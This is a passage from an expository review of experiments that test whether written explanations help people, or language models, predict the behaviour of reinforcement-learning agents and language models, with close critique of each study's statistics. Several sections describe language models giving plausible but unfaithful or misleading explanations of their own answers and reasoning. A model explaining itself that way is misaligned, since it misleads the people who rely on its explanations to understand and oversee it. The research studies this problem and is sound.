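In the bottle-opening experiment, people predicted the robot better after reading a short text about what it had done, but the researchers had to write each text themselves. A language model could write such explanations for any agent on request, but some might sound sensible and be wrong about the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a summary of an agent's apparent decision rules and asked it to explain the agent's latest move. People predicted the next move much better after reading these explanations, perhaps partly because the text told them where the agent was going.

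### From observed moves to a written reason

The agents, a medic and an engineer, work in a simulated disaster area with 20 rooms. The engineer can remove rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic can rescue victims. They follow one of three strategies. Under Rescue, they deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under Fixed, they follow a set route and ignore everything else. If the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and a room with rubble, the move fits Search and Rescue equally well.

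The method has three steps:

1. A program trains a decision tree to copy the agent. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a room contains rubble, that ends in an action.
2. To explain a move, the program follows the tree from the first question to the action and keeps the questions and answers along the way. This is the decision path. A Search agent's path mostly concerns which rooms the agents have explored, while a Rescue agent's path mostly concerns rubble.
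3. A template turns the path into sentences. The language model receives these with a description of the game, an account of what the path means, and three sample explanations by a human expert. It then writes a short explanation of the move.

The program doesn't need to look inside the agent, but it needs more than a recording because its training method, DAgger, also uses the agent's choices in situations that the tree gets into. The trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 96% of the time for Search and Rescue, and always for Fixed. The program gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, and even when they agree, the tree may have reached the action for a different reason.

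Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the explanations identified the agent's strategy and whether the language model could predict the next action from its own explanation. For comparison, they replaced the decision path with a sample of the agent's moves in other situations, or gave the model only the current situation. The table shows results for GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

| Agent | What the language model received | Strategy identified | Next action predicted |
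|---|---|---|---|
| Search, in ambiguous situations | Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| | Sampled moves | 0% | 5% |
| | Current situation only | 0% | 30% |
| Fixed | Decision path | 80% | 40% |
| | Sampled moves | 5% | 65% |
| | Current situation only | 0% | 35% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 identified the agents' strategy as Rescue, presumably because a sensible rescuer would follow it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 received the sampled moves as rows of ones and zeros but the decision path in words. GPT-4 could predict the Fixed agent's moves without identifying its strategy. From the sampled moves, it detected that the agent kept going north and south, so it often predicted the next move correctly but gave the wrong reason for it. With the decision path, it usually identified the strategy but predicted fewer moves correctly.

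### What people predicted

The 29 participants, mostly university students, did not know which strategy an agent was following. In the prediction task, they watched an animation of its moves so far and predicted the next one. They then read one of four explanations, marked any incorrect information, and predicted the same move again. The language model wrote one explanation from the decision path and another from sampled moves. The third was the decision path in template sentences, and a human expert wrote the fourth.

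Zhang and colleagues plot the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each condition and report the differences between conditions as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone who is right half the time has odds of 1, and someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, so the odds ratio between them is 4. People predicted significantly better with the decision-path explanation than with sampled moves, the template or no explanation, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which of the three odds ratios belongs to which comparison.

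| Odds ratio in favour of the decision-path explanation | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 14.15 (p < 0.001) | Sampled moves | No explanation |
| 18.14 (p < 0.001) | Template | Sampled moves |
| 4.01 (p = 0.006) | No explanation | Template |

The difference changes how the other three conditions compare. Suppose people were right 80% of the time with the decision-path explanation (an invented figure). By the main text's matching, they would have been right about 50% of the time without an explanation, 22% after reading about sampled moves and 18% after reading the template. By the appendix's matching, they would have been right 22% of the time without an explanation, 18% with sampled moves and 50% with the template.

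The appendix's version is easier to believe. The template contains the same decision path the language model worked from, so it would be odd if reading it made people much worse at predicting. The comparison with no explanation also had the most data, which should make it the most precise, and 14.15 has the smallest standard error of the three. But the appendix also contradicts its own list of hypotheses, so it is unclear whether the explanation multiplied people's odds of being right by about 14 or by about 4.

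Everyone made a prediction without an explanation before reading one, so these predictions far outnumbered those made with any single explanation. The chart reduces their number by a factor of four to make the bars comparable, which should leave the proportion of correct answers roughly the same.

Participants also had a second attempt at each prediction, and some might have improved just by thinking again. The second attempt cannot account for the advantage over sampled moves or the template, because people who read those explanations had one too.

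### Comparison with an expert's explanations

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their explanations worked as well as the expert's. They compared pairs of predictions, one made with each kind of explanation. Only pairs in which one prediction was right and the other wrong can show a difference, and there were 16 of these. The p-value was 0.455, which corresponds to one kind of explanation giving the right prediction in 10 pairs and the other in 6. The published statistics do not show which kind did better.

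A split of 10 to 6 is weak evidence for either a difference between the explanations or equality. In a much larger experiment, the explanation that was ahead here might win anywhere from about 35% to 85% of pairs, so it could be somewhat worse than the other or far better. With only 16 pairs, the split would have had to be at least 13 to 3 to be statistically significant. To show that the explanations were about equally good, the experimenters would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

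When participants compared two explanations of the same move in a separate task, they did prefer the expert's to the language model's (p < 0.001).

### False but plausible explanations

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. In an explanation of an agent's behaviour, the false information may concern the situation or the agent's reasons. If the explanation says that a room contains rubble, a reader can check the map. But if it says that the medic is moving west to rescue a victim, she may have to wait to find out whether that is true. The participants' tutorial included an example like this, in which the medic walked straight past the victim. The explanation described what a sensible medic would do given the map, but this medic was doing something else. A language model that explains its own answers could make the same kind of mistake.

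Participants' marks were not significantly related to the actual false statements (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.609). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements. This may be true, but the study is too small to establish it. Given the large standard error, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anything from about 0.26 to 10, so people might be unable to spot the errors or fairly good at it.

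False statements did not significantly affect people's predictions either. Many of them may not have mattered, since a mistake about a distant room need not change the agent's next step. Statements that people thought were false had a clearer effect, but only in the comparison between the decision-path explanations and the expert's. In that comparison, people's odds of predicting correctly were 82% lower after explanations they had marked as faulty.

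People's preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them predict the agent's actions. Participants did not significantly prefer the decision-path explanation to the one based on sampled moves (p = 0.28), although the decision-path explanation led to far better predictions. In interviews, some participants said they knew the sampled-moves explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it at least as much because it could have been true of another agent.

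The team had found something similar in an earlier version of the study, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Forty people made 1,106 judgments, each time choosing the more helpful of two explanations of a move. They could see what the agent did afterwards, so they had a chance to notice a false reason. Half the explanations based on sampled moves contained a false fact or faulty reasoning, but people's preferences did not differ significantly between those explanations and the accurate ones. The researchers suggest that people either did not notice the errors or did not mind them. The study did not test whether people could predict the agent's actions, so it cannot show whether the errors misled them.

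In that study, people preferred the decision-path explanations to those based on sampled moves, and did not prefer the expert's explanations. Neither result held in 2025. In a second experiment in 2023, ten people could also question the language model about its explanations. They found this helpful when the agent was following Search, but not when it was following Rescue. They had often assumed that the agent would clear rubble and save victims at once, and the language model's explanations reflected the same assumption. A false explanation that matches this assumption would be especially hard to notice.

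### Earlier explanations of cause and effect

Before language models could write explanations, researchers filled in templates. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did this for an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a graph by hand showing what affects what in the game, and a program estimated the strength of each link from the agent's training. To explain an action, the program gave the action's immediate effect and the agent's final goal. For example, one explanation was that the agent built a supply depot to have more depots, because its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. People could also ask why the agent had not done something else.

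In the experiment, 120 participants in four equal groups watched five clips of the agent, and three of the groups could ask for explanations. All participants then watched eight new clips and either predicted the agent's next action or answered "I don't know". In four of these clips, the agent's reasons followed a chain of causes that participants had already seen, and in the other four, its reasons combined several chains. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1. The last column shows a second set of scores that gave no credit for "I don't know".

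| What participants received | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal explanation with more detail | 10.20 | 63% |
| Text naming the variable that the action would probably increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| Video only | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal explanation was significantly better than the video alone (p = 0.006) and the text about variables (p = 0.034) after correction for multiple comparisons. The more detailed version was not significantly better than either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned a score of 8, so the video group gained little from its predictions.

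This is good evidence that an explanation can help people predict an agent's actions, because people were tested on new clips without the explanations. It is weaker evidence that they understood the agent's priorities, because the explanations also taught them how the game works. Someone who learns that attacking requires an army can predict what many sensible players will do. The explanations did not significantly increase people's trust in the agent.

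A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tested the causal explanations again alongside a new kind that also named a later action. The new kind might add that training marines would enable the agent to attack. Each of the 90 participants saw three scenarios built with StarCraft II, with a different kind of explanation in each, and answered four questions per scenario.

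| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Explanation with a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The published results give both figures for the causal explanation in the first scenario.)

The causal explanations did less well this time. Participants did better with them than with no explanation only in the first scenario, and only in a test that treated each answer as if it came from a different person (p = 0.019). A test that compared people's scores gave p = 0.056. The explanations with a later action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios in both tests. Their advantage was largest in the third, where participants had to say what they should do next to help the agent. Answering correctly requires some idea of the agent's plan,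 but it is not the same as predicting the agent's next action.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) tested *CausalXRL*, a recent system in the same tradition, by asking eight experienced players to predict what would happen over the next few steps of a strategy game. All eight were right with a graph of causes and effects, compared with four of eight without it. The experimenters describe this evidence as exploratory. If each player answered one question under each condition, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Players without the graph could still look back through the game and see how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice, so the test did not compare the graph with behaviour alone.

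*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a 2025 study of agent teams, has a similar limitation. It compared its summaries of teamwork with another explanation, so it cannot show whether people would have done just as well by watching the team.

### Naming what the agent avoids

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler experiment that shows more directly what people can gain from a sentence about an agent's reasons. The agent had to reach a green square by going up or down around an obstacle. Some of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous to it, but participants did not know which. The experimenters chose the dangerous colour only after participants had first predicted the agent's route, so that everyone's first answer was wrong. That colour then stayed the same in two more episodes,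 while the layout changed.

To produce the explanations, the experimenters trained a separate model for each source of reward alongside the agent. Each model learns how strongly its source bears on an action:

influence of the action = size of the reward from this source + γ × influence of the most affected next action

Here, γ is again the discount factor. The program ignores the reward's sign, so danger and success both count as strong influences. It then averages each influence along the agent's path and along the path the person expected, and turns the difference into a sentence. For example, she might read that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up feels safer.

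The 81 participants received this explanation, a heat map of expected rewards, the average Q-value of each path, or nothing beyond the correct answer.

| Explanation | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heat map | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *50%* | *25%* |

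Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that only the difference between the sentence and no explanation was significant. Their test statistic would be significant for a comparison of two groups, but not for a comparison of four (about p = 0.22). The percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people with the sentence and 11 of 20 without an explanation. An exact test of these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evidence is modest.

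Of the three explanations, only the sentence names the dangerous colour. A person who sees that one path has an average Q-value of 9.85 and the other 9.69 knows which the agent prefers, but still has to work out why. Once she knows that the agent avoids blue, she can easily predict its route in the new layouts. Here, telling people one of the agent's values does seem to have helped them predict, probably because they had only two routes to consider and needed almost no planning.

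### How much of the next move the text gives away

In the rescue game, an explanation of the current move can come close to stating the next one. In one of the sample explanations for the language model, an engineer moves east from room (0, 2) to room (1, 2) and may be going to room (2, 2), the next room east, to remove the rubble there. A reader who accepts this will predict another move east without having to compare Search with Rescue or work out anything from the earlier moves.

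The tutorial told participants to predict the agent's future action based on the explanation. Participants who did so would score well when the explanation gave the right destination and badly when it gave a wrong one, regardless of what they understood about the agent. The scores therefore partly measure whether the language model identified the agent's destination and described it clearly.

GPT-4 correctly predicted a Rescue agent's next action from the decision-path explanation 80% of the time when the agent was still on its way to a goal, but only 40% of the time when the current action would complete the goal. Zhang and colleagues think accuracy was lower in the second case because the path covers only the rules behind the current action, which are seldom enough to determine the next one. People may have had the same difficulty, but the published analysis does not separate their predictions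 by how close the agent was to its goal.

Knowing that the engineer always clears rubble before exploring lets a reader predict its choices on any map, whereas knowing only that it is heading for the rubble in room (2, 2) is no longer useful once that rubble is gone. An explanation that reliably gives the agent's immediate destination is still useful, and may be enough for a passenger. People in this experiment made their second prediction just after reading about the agent's latest move, so they could succeed with either kind of knowledge. The StarCraft participants had to predict from new clips without explanations, so they needed knowledge that applied across situations.

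## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

In the rescue game, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to explain another agent's moves. Language models can also explain their own answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. A person who reads a model's explanation of one answer might be able to predict how it will answer the next question. In several experiments, other language models made better predictions when they had these explanations, but the evidence that the explanations help people is much weaker.

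Experimenters wrote down the weights that the Pacman agents gave to different considerations, but nobody does this for a language model. That makes it hard to score a test of whether someone has inferred the model's values, so researchers nearly always test how well its answers to questions can be predicted.

### Predictions before and after an explanation

The usual design predates today's language models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) studied two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its output on new inputs, and they tested this in two ways.

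In the forward test, people studied 16 examples of the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the classifier's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

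Hase and Bansal chose the inputs so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. Otherwise, people could have scored well just by giving the right answer. This precaution matters even more with a language model that is usually right, because anyone who knows the subject can predict most of its answers without understanding the model.

The 32 students made 2,166 predictions with five kinds of explanation, and only two results were statistically significant. LIME, a method that lists the most influential features with their weights, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (p = 0.014). Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by almost 10 points from an average of 63% (p = 0.032). Each was the best of ten comparisons, and neither is significant at a threshold adjusted for that many comparisons (0.005).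 The margins of error were about 10 points, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

As in the rescue game, some of the improvement may have come from a second try. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by 2 to 10 points. In the forward test, it rose with two and fell with three, which suggests a second try did not help much there.

People also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their predictions were not clearly more accurate after explanations they had rated highly, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped, as in the Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues.

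One failure shows why related inputs are a hard test. The classifier had labelled a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one method gave that word alone as the reason. The altered sentence used "teary" instead, along with other changes. Knowing that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label didn't tell a reader what the label would be without it. The label changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right after people had seen the various explanations.

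### Inferring the answers to related questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it lets a reader correctly infer how the model will answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, and explained that the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. From this sensible explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but it said the opposite.

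Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures:

precision = inferences that match the model's answers / questions for which the reader can infer an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of those questions

Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. (This explanation is an example from Chen and colleagues, and the rest is invented.) The model is then asked whether sparrows, robins, ostriches, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so that question is excluded, and the reader infers "yes" for the four birds. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and robins but "no" for ostriches and penguins, the precision is 2/4, or 0.5. The "no" answers are correct, but they still count against the explanation because a reader who believed it would have predicted "yes".

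One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can sparrows fly?" share one word out of three. The same is true of every pair in the example, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. An explanation that implied answers to questions on a wider range of topics would score higher.

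Chen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, and paid people online to infer the models' answers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations that the models wrote before answering were about as precise as those they wrote afterwards. People also judged how plausible the explanations were, but the correlation with precision was close to zero (about 0.02). Developers have long since replaced these models, but *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer generated text by having people check each part of an explanation separately.

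A precision of 80% is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because there was no comparison with readers who had no explanation. Readers also saw the original question and answer, which may have been enough. If a model answers that eagles can fly, most people would guess that it will answer the same way about sparrows. Precision also leaves out the questions for which readers could not infer an answer. On average, they could infer one for at most 59% of the related questions, depending on which program wrote the questions. If they were right about 80% of these and guessed the rest with 50% accuracy, they would be right about 68% of the time.

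### Measuring what the explanation adds

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model really reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of this for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote that admission and propose a test based on prediction. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, then predicts the model's answer to the related question with and without the explanation. The score is the normalised gain:

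normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that an explanation achieves. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so its normalised gain is 33%. A negative score means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from a set of moral dilemmas and from real data about patients, employees, bank customers and others. Each related question differed from the original in no more than two details. For example, a pair might describe two patients who differ only in age. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains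 of 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and fell less for the other four families. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The differences are consistent enough to support this, but they are small. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

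The average gain was lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. In the dilemmas, a self-driving car has to hit one group of people or another, so they come closest of all the questions to revealing a model's priorities. In one case, the car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it spared the women both times. Comparing the two choices would give a person better evidence of GPT-5.2's priorities than reading only the explanation.

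Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models and 13% to 15% for two of the smallest. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. This makes some prediction errors unavoidable. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, but the actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall was not due to randomness.

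A later study, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found no such benefit when five language models used explanations to predict the answers of two others. Further training led the two models to write confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues' questions are simpler than most conversations with a language model. Only one or two details of a short description change, so a predictor can easily apply an explanation that names the details that matter.

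### How well people predict the answers

The predictors in both of these 2026 studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models frequently. The study used the same kind of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The table groups the seven kinds of follow-up question by how Hong and Roth produced them.

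| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses a condition | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| **All** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about five points, so the explanations may not have helped at all. Participants also made their predictions without explanations first, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy, but these results are too weak to support that. The explanations did make people much more confident in their predictions, raising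 their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38.

People did worse than guessing when the follow-up question reversed a condition. For example, GPT-4 answered that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. It explained that Oscars have a different purpose, that they are the wrong size and weight, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether you could use them if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes one of GPT-4's reasons and leaves the other two. To predict the answer, a reader needs to know how much each reason counted, which GPT-4 didn't explain.

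Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. They did best when the explanation contained a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up question. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant had predicted correctly without an explanation but changed her mind after reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. She wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

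Since 2025, researchers have published several studies in which language models predict other language models' behavior, but very few in which people make the predictions. Experiments in which people infer a language model's priorities from its explanations are even rarer. In this experiment, GPT-4 also only answered questions. A language model that works as an agent takes many actions in a row, and an explanation of one action may be of little help in predicting the rest.

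### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but replacing the people with a language model can give misleading results. Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to two model judges. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, compared with two for people.

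Part of this gap comes from the scoring. People had to predict "yes" or "no" every time, while the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. In one condition, GPT-4.1 judged explanations that GPT-4 had written step by step:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to guess | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct overall, as scored | 66.0% | 80.9% |
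| Correct overall if it had tossed a coin instead of declining | 78% | 85% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The 15-point gain shrinks to about seven points under the rule applied to people, and most of the remaining gain comes from the judge guessing more often.

The judges' predictions also differed from people's. On the questions both had answered, GPT-3.5's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time. GPT-4.1's matched about 57% of the time, based on an average of the published figures. Two random guessers would agree about half the time.

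Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.49 on the general-knowledge questions, close to the 0.50 at which people agreed with each other. GPT-3 agreed with people at only 0.34. But the task was to decide whether an explanation logically implied an answer, which leaves less room for judgement than predicting what a model will do. Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4 in place of people to predict which of two replies a model would prefer. On that task, GPT-4 agreed with people at 0.30, and people agreed with each other at 0.27. Because people agreed so little, GPT-4's similar score doesn't show that it is a good substitute for them.

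A language model may also be able to predict another model's answers in ways a person can't. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that model predictors can bypass the explanation. For example, a predictor that resembles the model it is predicting could answer the follow-up question itself and expect the other model to give the same answer. Mayne and colleagues remove this part of the score by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation, but the result doesn't show how much someone without that advantage would gain from reading the same explanation.

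Style may also affect people and model judges differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that making an explanation more fluent without adding information hardly improved a model judge's predictions. Fluent prose might still make a person more confident, as GPT-4's explanations did for Hong and Roth's volunteers. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared model judges with people on a different task. It found significant differences on most of its measures and concluded that models cannot yet fully replace people.

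Researchers who want to use a model judge therefore need to check it against people on a sample of the same questions, under the same rules. They should compare how much explanations improve the accuracy of each, as well as how often the judge and people agree. If explanations improve the judge's accuracy but not people's, the judge's score shows only how well one language model can use another's explanations.

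### Following the steps of a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and people may read it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this reasoning affected later ones. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote about simple arithmetic problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had affected it.

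The 80 participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 questions. They saw the reasoning up to a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change the marked one if removed. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Participants who had more experience with AI or spent longer on a question did no better. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (42% according to the paper's abstract).

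In one problem, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints, and the marked sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, although an obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Removing the restatement probably made no difference because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself, while removing the remark changed what the model wrote next.

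The test therefore identifies sentences whose removal changes what the model writes next, and these may not be the sentences that contain the information it needs. People might do better if asked which facts an answer depends on. Participants were also much more accurate about DeepSeek-R1, at 38%, than about Qwen-3, at 21%, which is worse than guessing.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning texts at face value. Their results support this for tracing how one step led to another. Predicting a model's answers is a separate skill, which these problems could not test because both models solved all of them. Anyone who could do the arithmetic would have predicted the answers without reading the reasoning.

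## How to design a test that isolates the explanation

In many experiments so far, people could score well by copying the explanation, relying on common sense or thinking for longer, and you can't tell from the score alone which they did.

Tests with people are uncommon. According to Towers and colleagues, a 2024 survey by Milani, Topin and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. The field is larger than that sample. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024.

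In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers complain that even researchers who test people tend to ask for opinions. They want experiments to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Many researchers take their questions from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that using them without a grounding in survey design can bias the results. But a question from that paper can also test understanding. Anderson and colleagues drew on the paper when they asked people to describe the tank's method, then scored the answers against how the agent actually worked.

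### How the experiments compare

The table sets out the main designs. "Guessing" is the score that random answers would earn.

| Experiment | Task for participants | Bare-behaviour control | Explanation available at test | New situations | Guessing | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout game (Yuan and colleagues) | Set the scouts' current weights | Yes | Appeared earlier in the round | No | Tau of 0 | 45 |
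| Reward heat maps on a grid (Sanneman and colleagues) | Rank features and plan a path | No | Yes | No | About 0.37 for ranking four features | 45 in all |
| Ms. Pacman (Towers and colleagues) | Pick the agent's goal from four | No | Yes | Yes, each with its own explanation | 25% | 100, who used every explanation |
| Highway driving (Septon and colleagues) | Say which of two rewards the agent prioritised, if either | Yes, but only the controls saw video | Yes | No | 33% | About 32 |
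| Self-driving car (Huang and colleagues) | Pick the car's path from four | Random drives, in a follow-up | No | Yes | 25% | About 27 |
| Grid games (Lee and colleagues, 2024) | Predict the agent's path | Chosen examples alone | No | Yes | Varies with the grid | 68 |
| Strategy game (Anderson and colleagues) | Predict the target from four, then describe the agent | Yes | Not for the current prediction | Yes | 25% for prediction | 30 to 32 |
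| Bottle-opening robot (Edmonds and colleagues) | Predict the next of eight actions | Yes | No | New run, same bottle | 12.5% | 30 |
| StarCraft II (Madumal and colleagues) | Predict the next action | Yes | No | Yes | "I don't know" earned half marks | 30 |
| Rescue game (Zhang and colleagues) | Predict the next move | Same people, before reading | Yes | No | Varies with the map | 29 in all |
| GPT-4's answers (Hong and Roth) | Predict a yes-or-no answer | Same people, before reading | Yes | Yes | 50% | 28 in all |

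Nearly all the experiments that removed the explanation and tested people on new situations tested prediction. In the first four rows, which cover questions about goals or weights, people could see the explanation while they answered or had just seen it. If explanations seem to help people infer values more than predict actions, this may be partly because the value tests were easier to pass just by reading the explanation.

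### A control that differs only in the explanation

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation in every study, to show whether people would do about as well by guessing or lean towards certain answers. This is feasible even when a study compares many techniques. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with agents, compared several kinds of explanation, including decision trees and counterfactuals, with a no-explanation baseline.

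However, the group without the explanation has less to read and less reason to spend time on the task, as happened in the scout game. To rule out an effect of the extra time, a second control group can read a text of the same length that describes the agent's actions without giving reasons. If the explanation group does better than this group, the content of the explanation must be responsible.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as the baseline. The Ms. Pacman study had such a baseline, because one of its four explanations was a sentence describing the next move. But the sentence didn't show the agent moving, so comparing it with the similar-situation video doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing the agent's behaviour. Septon and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their control groups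 watched videos while the groups with reward bars saw only still images. To avoid both problems, every group should watch the same clips.

Experimenters can equalize time in two ways. They can show each clip for the same number of seconds in every group, which prevents the explanation group from studying the clips for longer. Or they can let people read at their own pace and give the control group more clips to fill the time. The second comparison is more useful to a designer, who could use five minutes of a passenger's time to show either explanations or more driving.

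People who answer before and after reading an explanation may improve just because they get a second try, so the experiment needs a control group that also answers twice but reads a neutral text in between.

Finally, experimenters should randomly assign individuals to groups. Anderson and colleagues assigned whole laboratory sessions instead, so everyone in a session received the same explanation. If an experimenter taught the game unusually well in one session, everyone there would have benefited, and this would look like an effect of the explanation being tested. Assigning whole sessions also provides less independent evidence than assigning the same number of people individually.

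### What people can see during the test

Removing the explanation before the test stops people from reading the answers off it, but also makes the test partly a memory test. That suits a passenger who reads about a car once and then rides in it for a year, but it is too strict for an operator who will always have the explanation in front of her. To test operators, experimenters could add a second block of questions with the explanation restored and report the two scores separately.

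Removal doesn't help if the explanation has already stated the answer, as the scout game's full explanations largely did. Gyevnar and Towers point out that each kind of test restricts what an explanation may contain:

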